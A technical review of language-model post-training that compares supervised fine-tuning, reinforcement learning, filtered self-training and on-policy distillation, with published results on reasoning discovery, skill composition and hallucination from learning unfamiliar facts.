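The best-known candidate for discovery is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on examples of how to reason. The reward came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

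During training, the model's accuracy and the length of its answers both increased. It also began to check its work and change its approach, with phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider". DeepSeek called one such case an "aha moment". However, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of demonstrations when it built R1.

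R1-Zero shows that a model can learn long, self-correcting reasoning without any SFT examples of it. In the card game, RL without SFT failed, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base models. RL could start only because DeepSeek's base model sometimes wrote a correct answer in a format that the rule-based reward could score.

It is less clear whether R1-Zero discovered anything. People have long written "wait, that's wrong" in online mathematical discussions. If the pretraining text contained enough of this, the base model may already have corrected itself occasionally, and RL may only have made this common.

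### Are the solutions already in the base model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this is what RL does. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the same quantity as pass@N. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

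Lucky guesses could have produced this pattern, so the researchers read some of the reasoning. Among the school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes all its tests is nearly impossible.

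Training therefore made these models more reliable but narrower, much as extra epochs of SFT did in the previous section. In a theorem by Hou and colleagues, by contrast, RL learns every correct answer equally well. The theorem simplifies RL by assuming that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, while real RL reinforces only the answers it samples.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve, and that training on a stronger model's answers can go further. But their conclusion covers particular training runs, and they suggest that longer training and better exploration might change it. Even without discovering new solutions, making a model reliably produce one that it used to find once in 1,000 attempts is a real improvement for someone who can't check 1,000 answers.

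One reply comes from the 2025 paper ProRL, cited by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. ProRL reports that prolonged RL solved some problems that extensive sampling from the base model did not. Another reply, by Wen and colleagues (cited by Hou and colleagues), counts an answer only if both the answer and its reasoning are correct. By that measure, RL did extend what the base model could do.

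Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where Qwen3-4B-Base differs from a version of it trained with GRPO. They tested both models on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models had different first choices for the next token, they used the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions.

| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy of a single answer |
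|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the RL model | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

Borrowing so few tokens recovered about 90% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%, so most of the gain in accuracy did not require a loss of variety. Both had the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of computation, since the combination has to run both models for every token.

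This supports the view that the base model can already carry out most of the steps. But the remaining choices did not simply strengthen its existing preferences. When the program forced the same opening and then used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A method that sharpens the base model's whole distribution, somewhat like lowering the temperature, also brought no consistent gain on these problems.

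The result also shows that the phrase "already in the base model" is ambiguous, because a model can be able to produce every step of a solution and still hardly ever produce the whole solution. An answer in this experiment averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 came from the RL model. If the base model gave each of these a probability of 0.3, it would choose the same 250 about once in 10¹³⁰ answers. Its chance of a correct answer is higher than that, since many of the 250 must have had substitutes that worked as well. The base model does solve some of the problems unaided.

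### What would count as a discovery

To show that a model has discovered a new strategy, researchers have to define the strategy precisely enough to recognise it in an answer, because a correct result could also come from a familiar method. They also need to show that no training data, including the pretraining text, contained it. The starting model should fail to produce it in a large, stated number of attempts, and the trained model should use it reliably on new problems. A model that uses softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so a strategy can be absent from the starting model only in the sense that it is too rare to find by sampling. The criterion therefore depends on how much sampling exploration requires, as discussed earlier.

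Showing that RL itself produced the strategy also requires a comparison with filtered SFT, in which the model samples answers, checks them and trains on the successful ones. If filtered SFT finds the same strategy, then exploration was enough without RL's particular way of using the scores.

The usual language models don't meet the requirement about training data. Outsiders can't search all the text that went into DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that even the problems used for R1-Zero's RL came from unknown sources. A strategy could have appeared in a forum post, lecture notes or an answer written by another AI model.

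Sampling does not fill this gap, because a model may be capable of a strategy that it doesn't use under a particular prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, starting the answer with "Alright" raised the share of problems the base model solved within 16 attempts from 30% to 35%. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Some definitions of discovery would exclude nearly everything, because even new proofs use old lemmas and new programs use existing commands. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a model can combine familiar steps into a procedure it has not seen.

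### Combining skills

RL could teach a model such combinations even if the base model almost never produces them. Suppose a solution needs two skills, each of which the model uses correctly once in 1,000 attempts. If their successes are independent, the model uses both correctly once in a million attempts. But if RL rewards each skill separately on easier problems, it might raise both success rates to 90%, and the combination would then succeed 81% of the time. This assumes that a model with both skills can combine them, and several experiments tested that assumption.

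*OMEGA* (2025) found that after RL on two separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, whereas training on combined tasks improved the individual skills too.

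Results are better when training already includes some combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

Park, Kaur and Arora studied Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), treating each solution as a tree of operations. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solution trees had new shapes. They learned balanced expressions, such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle when most of the nesting was on the right, as in 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)). Difficulty therefore depended on the arrangement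 of the steps as well as their number.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combining them. In a 2025 experiment, Yuan and colleagues used RL to teach models to apply one invented function to the result of another. The models already knew each function separately. In *Select and Improve*, RL extended a model's ability to combine skills from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier SFT examples had included two-part problems. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may have already learned to combine functions during pretraining.

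### A language with a known history

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace one letter with several, or several with one. For example, the rules might allow dff to become b, ae to become c, and bc to become a. The model can then reduce dffae to a in three steps:

dffae → bae → bc → a

The pretraining data consisted of random chains of such steps, with one rule applied per step. The researchers generated all of the data, so they knew it contained no shortcuts such as going directly from bae to a.

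They then gave the model longer strings to reduce and rewarded it if the format and the last letter were correct. Answers could have at most 256 tokens. The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems would not fit, so the model needed shortcuts. A program could check whether each shortcut followed from the rules.

At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, so its average success rate was below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. RL training used only the three easier levels, but afterwards the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

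At first, RL mainly improved the ordinary steps. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook the ordinary steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts that combined successive steps were ones the model had used at earlier checkpoints, which suggests it had learned a stable set of methods. This nearly meets the criterion, although the "strategy" only merges steps the model already knew.

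Filtered SFT used the same problems as RL and the same check on the model's own answers. It improved faster at first, then levelled off while RL continued to improve. Filtered SFT also found some valid shortcuts, so the cross-entropy loss does not rule out discovery when the data keep changing. But it found fewer than RL, reused them less and produced many more invalid ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats failures. In a simplified analysis, GRPO makes a feature more likely if it is more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of 4 correct answers and 6 of 12 incorrect ones. GRPO would make the shortcut less likely, while filtered SFT would still train on the correct answer that contains it.

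That account seems incomplete. The shortcut appears in 7 of the 16 answers but only 1 of the 4 that filtered SFT keeps, so copying the kept answers should also make it rarer. Sampling noise or training too closely on the kept answers may also have contributed.

RL's success also depended on pretraining. When the pretraining chains seldom contained several reductions in a row, the model never reliably developed shortcuts during RL. Adding more reductions without placing them next to each other did not help. The model had to train on short sequences of steps before RL could compress them.

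The researchers repeated the central test on Qwen3-4B with Boolean circuits, chains of logical operations such as AND and OR. Because the model might already have known how to simplify these, the researchers replaced the operations with unfamiliar symbols. They then used SFT to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. After SFT, the model rarely solved the circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four levels of difficulty, respectively, with 16 attempts each. It also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits.

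The evidence for discovery is weaker here than in the artificial language. The symbols were new, but Qwen's pretraining text probably included Boolean algebra, and RL may have helped the model connect the symbols with rules it had already learned.

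## Experiments on who writes the examples

In the experiments on transfer, changing the training answers often mattered more than changing the loss. The answers can come from people, a stronger model or the model being trained, and a verifier or a teacher can judge them. Each source supplies different information, so the choice of source affects which limits of SFT remain.

### Writers who know more than the model

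In a 2023 lecture, Schulman described a problem that arises even when every training example is correct. In the case The Decoder reports, a dataset pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the right answer, *Solo*. If the film appeared in the pretraining text, the example teaches the model to state what it has already learned, but otherwise it teaches the model to name a film without having learned the answer.

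In the second case, Goldberg argues, the model may memorise this one pair, which does no harm but doesn't help it answer other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. The person writing the example can't tell whether the model knows the answer.

Leo Gao made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that imitates someone with more information has to guess what it is missing, and then acts as confidently as the person who knew. Suppose a model's pretraining suggests that an obscure painter came from one of three towns, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If every such question in the training data has a town as its answer, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the towns these probabilities and "I don't know" a probability of zero. The probabilities are well calibrated, but the user sees a single town, stated without doubt.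 If the model samples its answer, it is right 38% of the time.

Adding some "I don't know" answers doesn't solve this, because which questions should get them depends on what the model knows. If the model can answer a question, training it to say "I don't know" teaches it to withhold information. The same dataset can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another. Goldberg notes that a developer could teach a model to decline all questions on a topic, such as people, but this is a poor substitute for declining when it doesn't know.

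RL can teach a model when to say "I don't know" without anyone listing what the model knows. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only if p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. With c = 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining, so an ordinary right-or-wrong reward doesn't teach abstention. RL also can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Schulman and Goldberg both suggest using SFT to teach the phrase and RL to teach when to use it.

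One reader objected to Goldberg's essay by citing OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which the SFT models made up information less often than the RL models did. Another reader replied that the published chart combines models of several sizes, and that SFT did better only at 175 billion parameters.

Neither comment mentions that OpenAI's labellers looked for information absent from the input, in tasks such as summarisation. In such tasks, the person writing a demonstration and the model work from the same text, so the mismatch in knowledge hardly arises. OpenAI's reward also came from rankings by people, who can favour a convincing error. The result shows that RL doesn't automatically reduce invention, but it provides little evidence about training on unfamiliar facts.

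Other readers asked why a correct example would teach a model to invent anything. If training updates all the parameters, it could teach the model that the film is called *Solo*.

### Testing the argument on known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions. They asked Google's PaLM 2-M each question many times, with varying examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

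The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and it made more mistakes on other questions as it learned them. With one mixture, accuracy on test questions was 43.0% if training stopped early and 38.8% if it continued until the model had fitted the examples. Early stopping helped because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The resulting model declined to answer about 40% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those it answered. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, while the model that always answered got 43% right and 57% wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

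The experiment contradicts Goldberg's claim that truthful answering requires RL. SFT can teach a model when to abstain if the developer first measures what the model knows and writes the examples to match. The limit comes from writing examples without this measurement, which is extra work that the developer has to repeat for each new model.

It is less clear why learning new facts damages old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with newer open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Its accuracy on these facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

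To compare explanations, they then taught the model which country each of many fictional places was in. Some places had names assembled from those of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If unfamiliar facts teach a general habit of guessing, both kinds should reduce accuracy on real places by similar amounts. But accuracy fell by 39 points after a million facts with realistic names, and never by more than 4 points with random identifiers.

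Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece. In their simplified model of memory, the size of this push is proportional to the overlap between the two names' representations. Names made partly realistic and partly random caused intermediate amounts of forgetting, as this predicts:

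| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence about what damages existing knowledge, but weaker evidence against Schulman and Goldberg. Their argument is mainly about questions a model can't answer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model had already learned well. None of the training sets contained "I don't know", so all could have taught the model to always answer. The model may also have learned to guess only about identifiers, since it can distinguish a random identifier from a city's name.

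The interference can be reduced without removing the demonstrations. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's while it learned the new facts. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new ones as it did without the penalty. Penalising changes in the parameters worked much less well. When the developer only wants to teach the answer format, updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, is enough. With this restriction, the model learned almost none of the unknown facts and kept its accuracy on old ones at 93%.

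*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people in its pretraining data, and that mixing the old facts back in only partly helped.

*TruthRL* (2025) supports the calculation about rewards. It reports that RL with a right-or-wrong reward can make many more answers correct without preventing hallucinations, because nothing encourages the model to abstain. Its method scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately, and reduced hallucinations compared with RL that rewarded only correctness. So supervised fine-tuning and RL can both teach abstention, but only if developers design the labels or the reward to distinguish ignorance from error.

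### A stronger model as the writer

Many developers train on another model's answers because they are much cheaper than human ones, but the model that writes the answers still knows different things from the model being trained. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg added that it might learn to decline questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT had declined them.

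*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such models by training open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the crowdworkers could judge more easily than accuracy.

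Adding more imitation data of the same general kind barely helped, but starting from a larger base model improved results. Training on about 100,000 ChatGPT answers to a broad range of requests brought no gain on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but training only on answers to questions like those in the test raised the score greatly. The experiment showed that broad imitation was a poor way to transfer ability in general, though it didn't rule out using SFT to transfer a particular ability.

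Reasoning transferred far better. When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it also released smaller models trained with SFT on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. To test whether RL could do as well, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps. The percentages below are for single answers.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
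|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the base model | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

SFT outperformed RL on every test, by the widest margins on the hardest mathematics and programming. The comparison is useful for someone who already has access to R1, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. R1 is about twenty times as large as the student and had learned to reason through RL, so its examples contained the results of a much larger search. The SFT model could learn strategies from them that the smaller model's own RL run had not found. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more RL.

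The reasoning results differ greatly from those of 2023. In a later pair of models, the student acquired most of its teacher's ability but only part of its style. Zhang and colleagues, whose theory concerned students that can't represent their expert, compared R1-0528, an updated version of R1, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its answers. The student's accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 was only 5.5 percentage points lower, but the two models' answers differed considerably in length and in how often they contained words such as "wait" and "thus".

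The two studies differ in almost every other respect, including the base models, the subject and whether they involve long reasoning. A mathematical method also applies to new problems, while learning one painter's birthplace doesn't help with another's. That difference would explain why examples from a stronger model can teach reasoning well and factual knowledge badly.

A stronger model does not always write better training examples. Zhang and colleagues found that a student trained with SFT could match a teacher that was an RL-trained copy of itself. They also tried an outside teacher, the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its answers to these problems remained well short of its accuracy, and forgot more of its other abilities than when trained on the copy's answers. A student therefore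 does not necessarily become as accurate as the model that writes its examples, though the larger teacher is still the better choice if it gives the student a higher score than the copy does.

### When feedback makes up for weak examples

The quality of the writer can also distort comparisons between SFT and training on preferences. Many open models first learned from GPT-3.5's answers and then from preference labels by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage brought large gains, which seemed to show the value of training on preferences.

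Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), tested the effect of having GPT-4 write the demonstrations as well as judge the preference pairs. They trained several base models on a fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The standard procedure used 10% of the prompts for SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and the rest for DPO on GPT-4's preferences. The alternative used all the prompts for SFT on GPT-4's answers.

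When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, adding feedback from GPT-4 often raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, by more than 10 percentage points. But plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, its feedback added very little. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Most of the apparent gain from comparisons therefore came from using a stronger model. GPT-4's preferences contained information about good answers that GPT-3.5's demonstrations lacked. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, they already contained most of that information.

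But GPT-4 also judged the final models, and it may have rated answers like its own more highly. This could have helped the SFT models, which were trained directly on its answers, though the feedback-trained models had learned from its preferences. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, while for a language model, comparing can take more compute than writing because it has to read both answers.

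### The model's own answers, after a check

A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger teacher to use. The developer can instead use filtered SFT, which trains the model on its own answers that pass a verifier, and then repeat the process with the improved model.

An early version was *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a few examples of written reasoning and a large set of questions with known answers. If the model's reasoning led to the right answer, the example went into the training data. If it didn't, the model received the answer as a hint and generated reasoning that would lead to it. The hint was then removed from the example.

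The basic loop learns nothing from a question that the model never gets right, and the hints address this weakness. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, SFT on the answers alone reached 60.0%, the loop without hints reached 68.8%, and the loop with hints reached 72.5%. But the filter checks only the final answer, so examples with bad reasoning can pass. Each question has five options, so even nonsense reasoning passes one time in five, and a model can invent a poor justification for an answer it has just seen.

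Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler version with a single round. Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, which gave 35.9% accuracy, then sampled 100 solutions per problem and trained on the different correct ones. Accuracy rose to about 42% with solutions from that one model, and to 49.3% with correct solutions collected from several models. They attribute the gains to the number of distinct ways of solving each problem.

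Models can also rewrite other people's examples. Yu and colleagues describe methods that use the model's own answer when it is correct, and otherwise have the model reconstruct a correct answer from the reference solution. The rewritten answers keep the information in the reference but use wording the model is likely to produce, so training on them does less damage to its other abilities.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the loop in stages, which partly shows how much more RL adds. It starts each method from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had already been through SFT on mathematics.

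| Method | Who writes the answers | Weight of each answer in training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RFT | The starting model | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Online RFT | The current model | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| GRPO | The current model | Positive or negative, depending on a reward model's score |
| GRPO with step scores | The current model | As above, with separate scores for each step |

Each method did better than the one above it on two mathematics benchmarks. Online and offline RFT performed similarly at first, when the current model's outputs were still much like the starting model's. Later, online RFT did clearly better. Online RFT used ordinary cross-entropy loss, so its advantage over offline RFT came from fresh data.

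The step from online RFT to GRPO is harder to interpret because it changed two things, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. GRPO lowers the probability of poor answers, whereas RFT only discards them, and GRPO's reward model can also rank one correct answer above another.

### What failed answers add

Newer methods isolate the value of failures. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), one of the methods in Yu and colleagues' survey, keeps a supervised loss but trains on wrong answers as well. Suppose the old model passes a problem with probability r. Its answers are then a mixture of a distribution π⁺ over correct answers and a distribution π⁻ over wrong ones:

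π_old = r π⁺ + (1 − r) π⁻, and so π⁻ = (π_old − r π⁺) / (1 − r)

The model being trained is π⁺. SFT on correct answers raises their probability under π⁺. NFT also maximises the probability of wrong answers under π⁻, which, by the second formula, means lowering their probability under π⁺. For example, if r = 0.5 and a wrong answer had a probability of 0.1, lowering its probability under π⁺ to 0.02 raises it under π⁻ to 0.18.

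The 2025 paper that introduced NFT reports that, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT clearly outperformed RFT on mathematics and matched or surpassed GRPO. The paper also proves that NFT and GRPO are equivalent when every update uses fresh answers from the current model. A model can therefore learn from failures with the cross-entropy loss, as long as somebody labels them and there is a formula for using them.

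Failures also help preserve variety. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to a wrong answer, W, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two correct answers, R₁ and R₂. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, using the softmax arithmetic from the first theory section.

| Update | W | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SFT on R₁ | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Training against W | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

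SFT on R₁ makes the other correct answer less likely, whereas training against W makes both correct answers more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Models trained only against their failures often matched or surpassed ordinary RL on pass@k, for k up to 256. Models trained only on their successes did better with a single attempt but worse with many.

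Training a model to make its wrong answers less likely works only if it already gives good answers a reasonable probability. When nearly everything it writes is wrong, removing one mistake mostly makes other mistakes more likely. A failed answer can also contain many good steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated how much each step changed the chance of finishing correctly. Adding the model's own correct solutions to those from a stronger model helped about as much as doubling the number of problems. Also using its failures, scored step by step, helped about as much as having eight times as many problems.

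### The model's own answers, marked by a teacher

A stronger model can supply the marks for individual steps directly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it, computing the probability it would have given to each token at that point. A common implementation gives each token the mark

log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

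and uses these marks in place of rewards. Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", having given "54" a probability of 0.4, and the teacher gives it 0.01. The mark for that token is log(0.01/0.4), or −3.69. If the two models agree about the other tokens, their marks are close to zero. With a single reward for the whole answer, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, nothing would single out that token.

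The marks add up, on average over the student's answers, to the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher. Training therefore brings the student closer to the teacher on text that the student writes, which ordinary SFT has no examples of. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a version that compares the two models on several of the student's most likely tokens at each position. This gives more information per position than marking only the token the student chose.

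In the Qwen3 results that Thinking Machines quotes, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME'24 in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time RL needed to reach a lower score from the same starting point. The 1,800 hours exclude the teacher's training, which also involved RL. In Thinking Machines' own experiment, about 150 training steps raised a model from 60% to 70%. The company estimates that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute SFT would need, but the estimate relies on an untested extrapolation for SFT.

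Research in 2026 has shown that the method's results depend heavily on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 25.0% on AIME and tried two 7-billion-parameter teachers. A teacher from the student's own family, DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, raised the score to 27.1%. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had received further RL in mathematics, raised it to 32.8%. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) summarises research consistent with these results, which found that the teacher has to reason in a way compatible with the student's and also provide knowledge the student lacks.

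*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a good teacher's scores become unreliable when the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would write. The scores can also be badly balanced across tokens, and problems arise if the two models divide text into tokens differently. Scoring each token separately ignores how that token affects the rest of the answer. The paper shows that this approximation biases the update but makes it much less noisy, particularly in long answers.

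Another test raises doubts about how much the teacher's knowledge contributes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on only the least likely fifth of the student's tokens reproduced the full gain. Giving all of those tokens the same negative number, instead of the teacher's marks, worked about as well. In that setup, the student seems to have improved mainly by avoiding its own unlikely choices, somewhat as the chess models did at a low temperature. The survey limits this conclusion to one version of the loss, and a constant penalty could hardly explain why two teachers of the same size gave such different results.

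The student may not need to keep generating new answers either. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared the standard method with one that reuses a fixed set of the student's answers. Across a range of teachers and students, renewing the answers was often unnecessary, and it could do harm when teacher and student were poorly matched. *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, found that fresh answers were clearly better when a verifier was used. The difference may be because a teacher's marks give useful information about almost any answer, while filtering keeps only the successes, which become more frequent and more varied as the model improves.

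Researchers also disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when the teacher is an RL-trained copy of the student. Sriraman and colleagues treat this advantage as established and attribute it to the teacher's mistakes, while Zhang and colleagues found no advantage in three such experiments. They could both be right if their teachers differ in reliability. Sriraman and colleagues' variants of on-policy distillation did much better than SFT when the teacher answered school mathematics problems at a temperature of 4, which makes its choices far more erratic, but the methods performed similarly at a temperature of 1.

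Instead of a larger model, the teacher can be the student itself with a demonstration in its prompt, as in the self-distillation method mentioned at the start. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* adds other kinds of information that a teacher can use, such as the error message from a failed program.

### Which limits each source removes

The table compares the four sources on the three limits of SFT. The first row covers ordinary human demonstrations, written without testing what the model knows.

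| Source of the examples | Information about alternatives | Strategies beyond the original dataset | Connection to the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | Only those the writers know | Depends on the writers' judgement |
| A stronger model | None, unless it also compares answers | Those the stronger model has found | Depends on how that model was trained |
| The model itself, with a verifier | Right or wrong, if failures are kept | Those the model sometimes samples | Direct, as far as the verifier is accurate |
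| The model itself, with a teacher's marks | A mark for each token | Those the teacher favours and the student can reach | Indirect, since the aim is to match the teacher |

Only the method in the verifier row can take a model beyond what its writers and teachers already know, and it depends on the model sometimes succeeding unaided. None of the four methods automatically teaches a model to admit ignorance. That requires measuring what the model knows or penalizing a wrong answer more than no answer.

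## Reports from full training pipelines

Developers of released models usually combine several sources of training answers in successive stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, has eight stages. SFT comes first, then RL on reasoning, programming and instruction following, then three stages that teach the model to use tools. RLHF comes last, to improve open-ended writing, which no program can check.

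Scores published after each training stage show when an ability appeared but rarely what caused it, because each stage adds new data and more computation as well as a different training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the training data for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. SFT used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, DPO used 200,000 preference pairs, and RL used 105,000 prompts with automatic scoring. The order of the stages also matters, because a late stage can only improve on what earlier stages left undone.

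Developers also choose which version of a model to keep. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the team reports that it tried several learning rates at the SFT stage, picked the best candidates partly by their test scores, and averaged two of them. Some tests are also noisy. Scores from repeated runs of the same model on GPQA's science questions had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a gain of one or two points there means little.

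### Two families of open models

The institute's earlier Tülu 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiers. The table gives scores from *Tulu 3* (2024) for two model sizes. The average covers 12 tests.

| Test | 8B: SFT | DPO | RL | 70B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
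| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO brought nearly all of the average gain, but AlpacaEval accounts for about 43% of DPO's gain at 8 billion parameters and 54% at 70 billion. A language model judges the answers on that test, and language models also labelled the preference pairs, so DPO may have partly taught the model to write answers that such judges score highly. RL concentrated on mathematics and following precise instructions, and added little elsewhere. Safety scores ended below their SFT level at both sizes.

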